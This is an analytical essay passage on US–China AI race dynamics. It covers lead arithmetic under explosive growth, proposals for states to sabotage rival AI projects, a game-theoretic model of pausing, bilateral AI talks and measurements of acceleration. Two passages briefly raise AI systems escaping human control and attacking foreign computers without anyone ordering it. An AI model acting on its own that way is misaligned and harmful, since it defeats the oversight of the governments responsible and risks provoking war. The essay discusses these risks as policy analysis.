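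The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Suppose American output began doubling every six months and the rest of the world's output did the same one year later. The United States would gain two doublings on everyone else, which would raise its share to 57 per cent. With the same one-year lead but a doubling time of two and a half years, its share would rise to only 31 per cent.

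To reach 90 per cent of world output, the United States would have to grow 27 times as large relative to everyone else. If output doubled every six months, that would take a lead of almost two and a half years. If output grew as 1/(T − t), becoming infinite at time T, a one-year lead would be enough, but the United States would reach 90 per cent only two weeks before T, when its economy would be on course to double within a week. No proposed factory could reproduce itself that quickly, but tiny machines that copied themselves like bacteria might.

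A leading country could outgrow the rest of the world more easily if it kept others behind for longer. It could refuse to sell its robots, restrict chip exports, or buy up scarce minerals. But it would lose customers and suppliers, and other countries would have a strong reason to work together. It would also have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, which becomes harder as the profits from those sales grow.

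A larger economy doesn't automatically give a country control over others. A country with 57 per cent of world output could outspend everyone else put together, but its rivals would still have their nuclear weapons.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals could try to end a lead by sabotage as well as by catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one country dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on the project and quietly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

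Sabotage can work even if the damage is temporary. A rival that is four months behind can catch up by delaying the leader for four months. But the leader can also sabotage its rivals, and its better AI may make it more effective at doing so. The threat of sabotage could therefore lengthen a lead as well as shorten it.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the threat of sabotage is unlikely to be a reliable deterrent. One difficulty is knowing when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but an intelligence explosion driven by software could happen inside a building with no visible change outside. A state might act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over an ordinary training run if it acted on suspicion.

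A sabotaged developer could also restore its model from a backup and continue in another data centre, and destroying every copy would be much harder than interrupting training. Rendall and colleagues add that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something apparently harmless, though they think this could change if a government had clear evidence that its rival's AI was improving explosively. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a change in the balance of power.

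Such a crisis would be especially dangerous because AI capabilities are harder to compare than missiles, so two governments may honestly disagree about whose AI is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that a covert cyberattack could leave one side confident of winning a confrontation, unaware that its defences had already failed. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

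### When a state would choose to pause

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that any state that stopped would hand victory to its rivals. Roussel and colleagues test this with a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. They assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins. Pausing here means slowing down to make the system safe, so somebody still builds a superintelligence.

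The outcome depends on C, the cost of a catastrophe compared with the benefit of winning safely. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. A state will pause, provided the other does too, if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here W is the share of the benefit, from 0 to 1, that goes only to the winner, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85. B is the advantage a state gets from racing while the other pauses, and q is the chance that the other state wins if both make the same choice. In one example, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and B is 1.5.

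If the states are level, q is a half and the threshold is about 1.6. Below that, both race. From 1.6 to about 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races, because it fears a catastrophe more than defeat.

A lead changes this. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The other state can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races. Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

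The thresholds fall when the winner gains less. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, level states can agree to pause once C reaches about 0.8, half the previous figure. Anything that limits a lead also reduces what the winner gains. Governments that expect rivals to catch up quickly, or expect weapons to take years to build, have less to gain by racing and less to fear from losing. If they come to believe that a few months will decide who rules the world, they will be harder to persuade to pause.

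The model may make pausing look too safe, because it assumes that a careful developer faces no risk. It also treats each state as a single player that chooses once. A real government could pause, watch its rival and change its mind. This might make an agreement easier to start, but only if the government could tell whether its rival was cheating. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could prevent one even if both states wanted it.

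### Whether the United States and China are racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: it might lose, it might provoke a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But if enough American officials say there is a race, China may decide it has to join one.

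This is a reasonable reading of public behaviour, though a state racing in secret would have good reason to look relaxed. China's companies may also stay close behind the leading AI developers, whatever its government intends.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular discussions on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with a further exchange planned by November. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government would learn from the incident channel how far ahead the other was, but it could help prevent a war if an AI system attacked foreign computers on its own, because the government responsible could quickly say that no one had ordered the attack.

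Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research, which each side could do without trusting the other. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy to lose control of those weapons. A country could share AI safety research for a similar reason. But a technique that makes a model more obedient might also make it more useful to an army.

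### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies could answer many questions about acceleration from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There are no public figures for spending on those AI systems. Chan and colleagues think governments should consider requiring companies to report such figures.

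Better still, a company could give half its research teams its newest model, leave the rest with the previous one, and compare how much each group achieved over several months. If the newer model scored one point higher on Epoch AI's index and made research 5 per cent more productive, the feedback would be well below the threshold on any of the estimates above. If the gain were 20 per cent, governments would have reason to worry. The company would need many teams to tell these results apart, since some research projects succeed or fail by luck.

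Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If those times fell from months to weeks, a fixed lead would quickly become more valuable. Rising growth rates alone would not show that AI was heading towards a date T at which progress would become infinite. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by 10 percentage points, progress would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity.

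Independent testers would also have to compare the best unreleased models in the United States and China, because released models may not show the true gap. Neither government is likely to allow this soon. The industrial delay would be easier to measure. Testers could ask an AI to get a factory to make a machine that nobody has made before, and record how long it takes to produce the first thousand that work. If that took three years, a four-month lead would run out long before the machines were ready.
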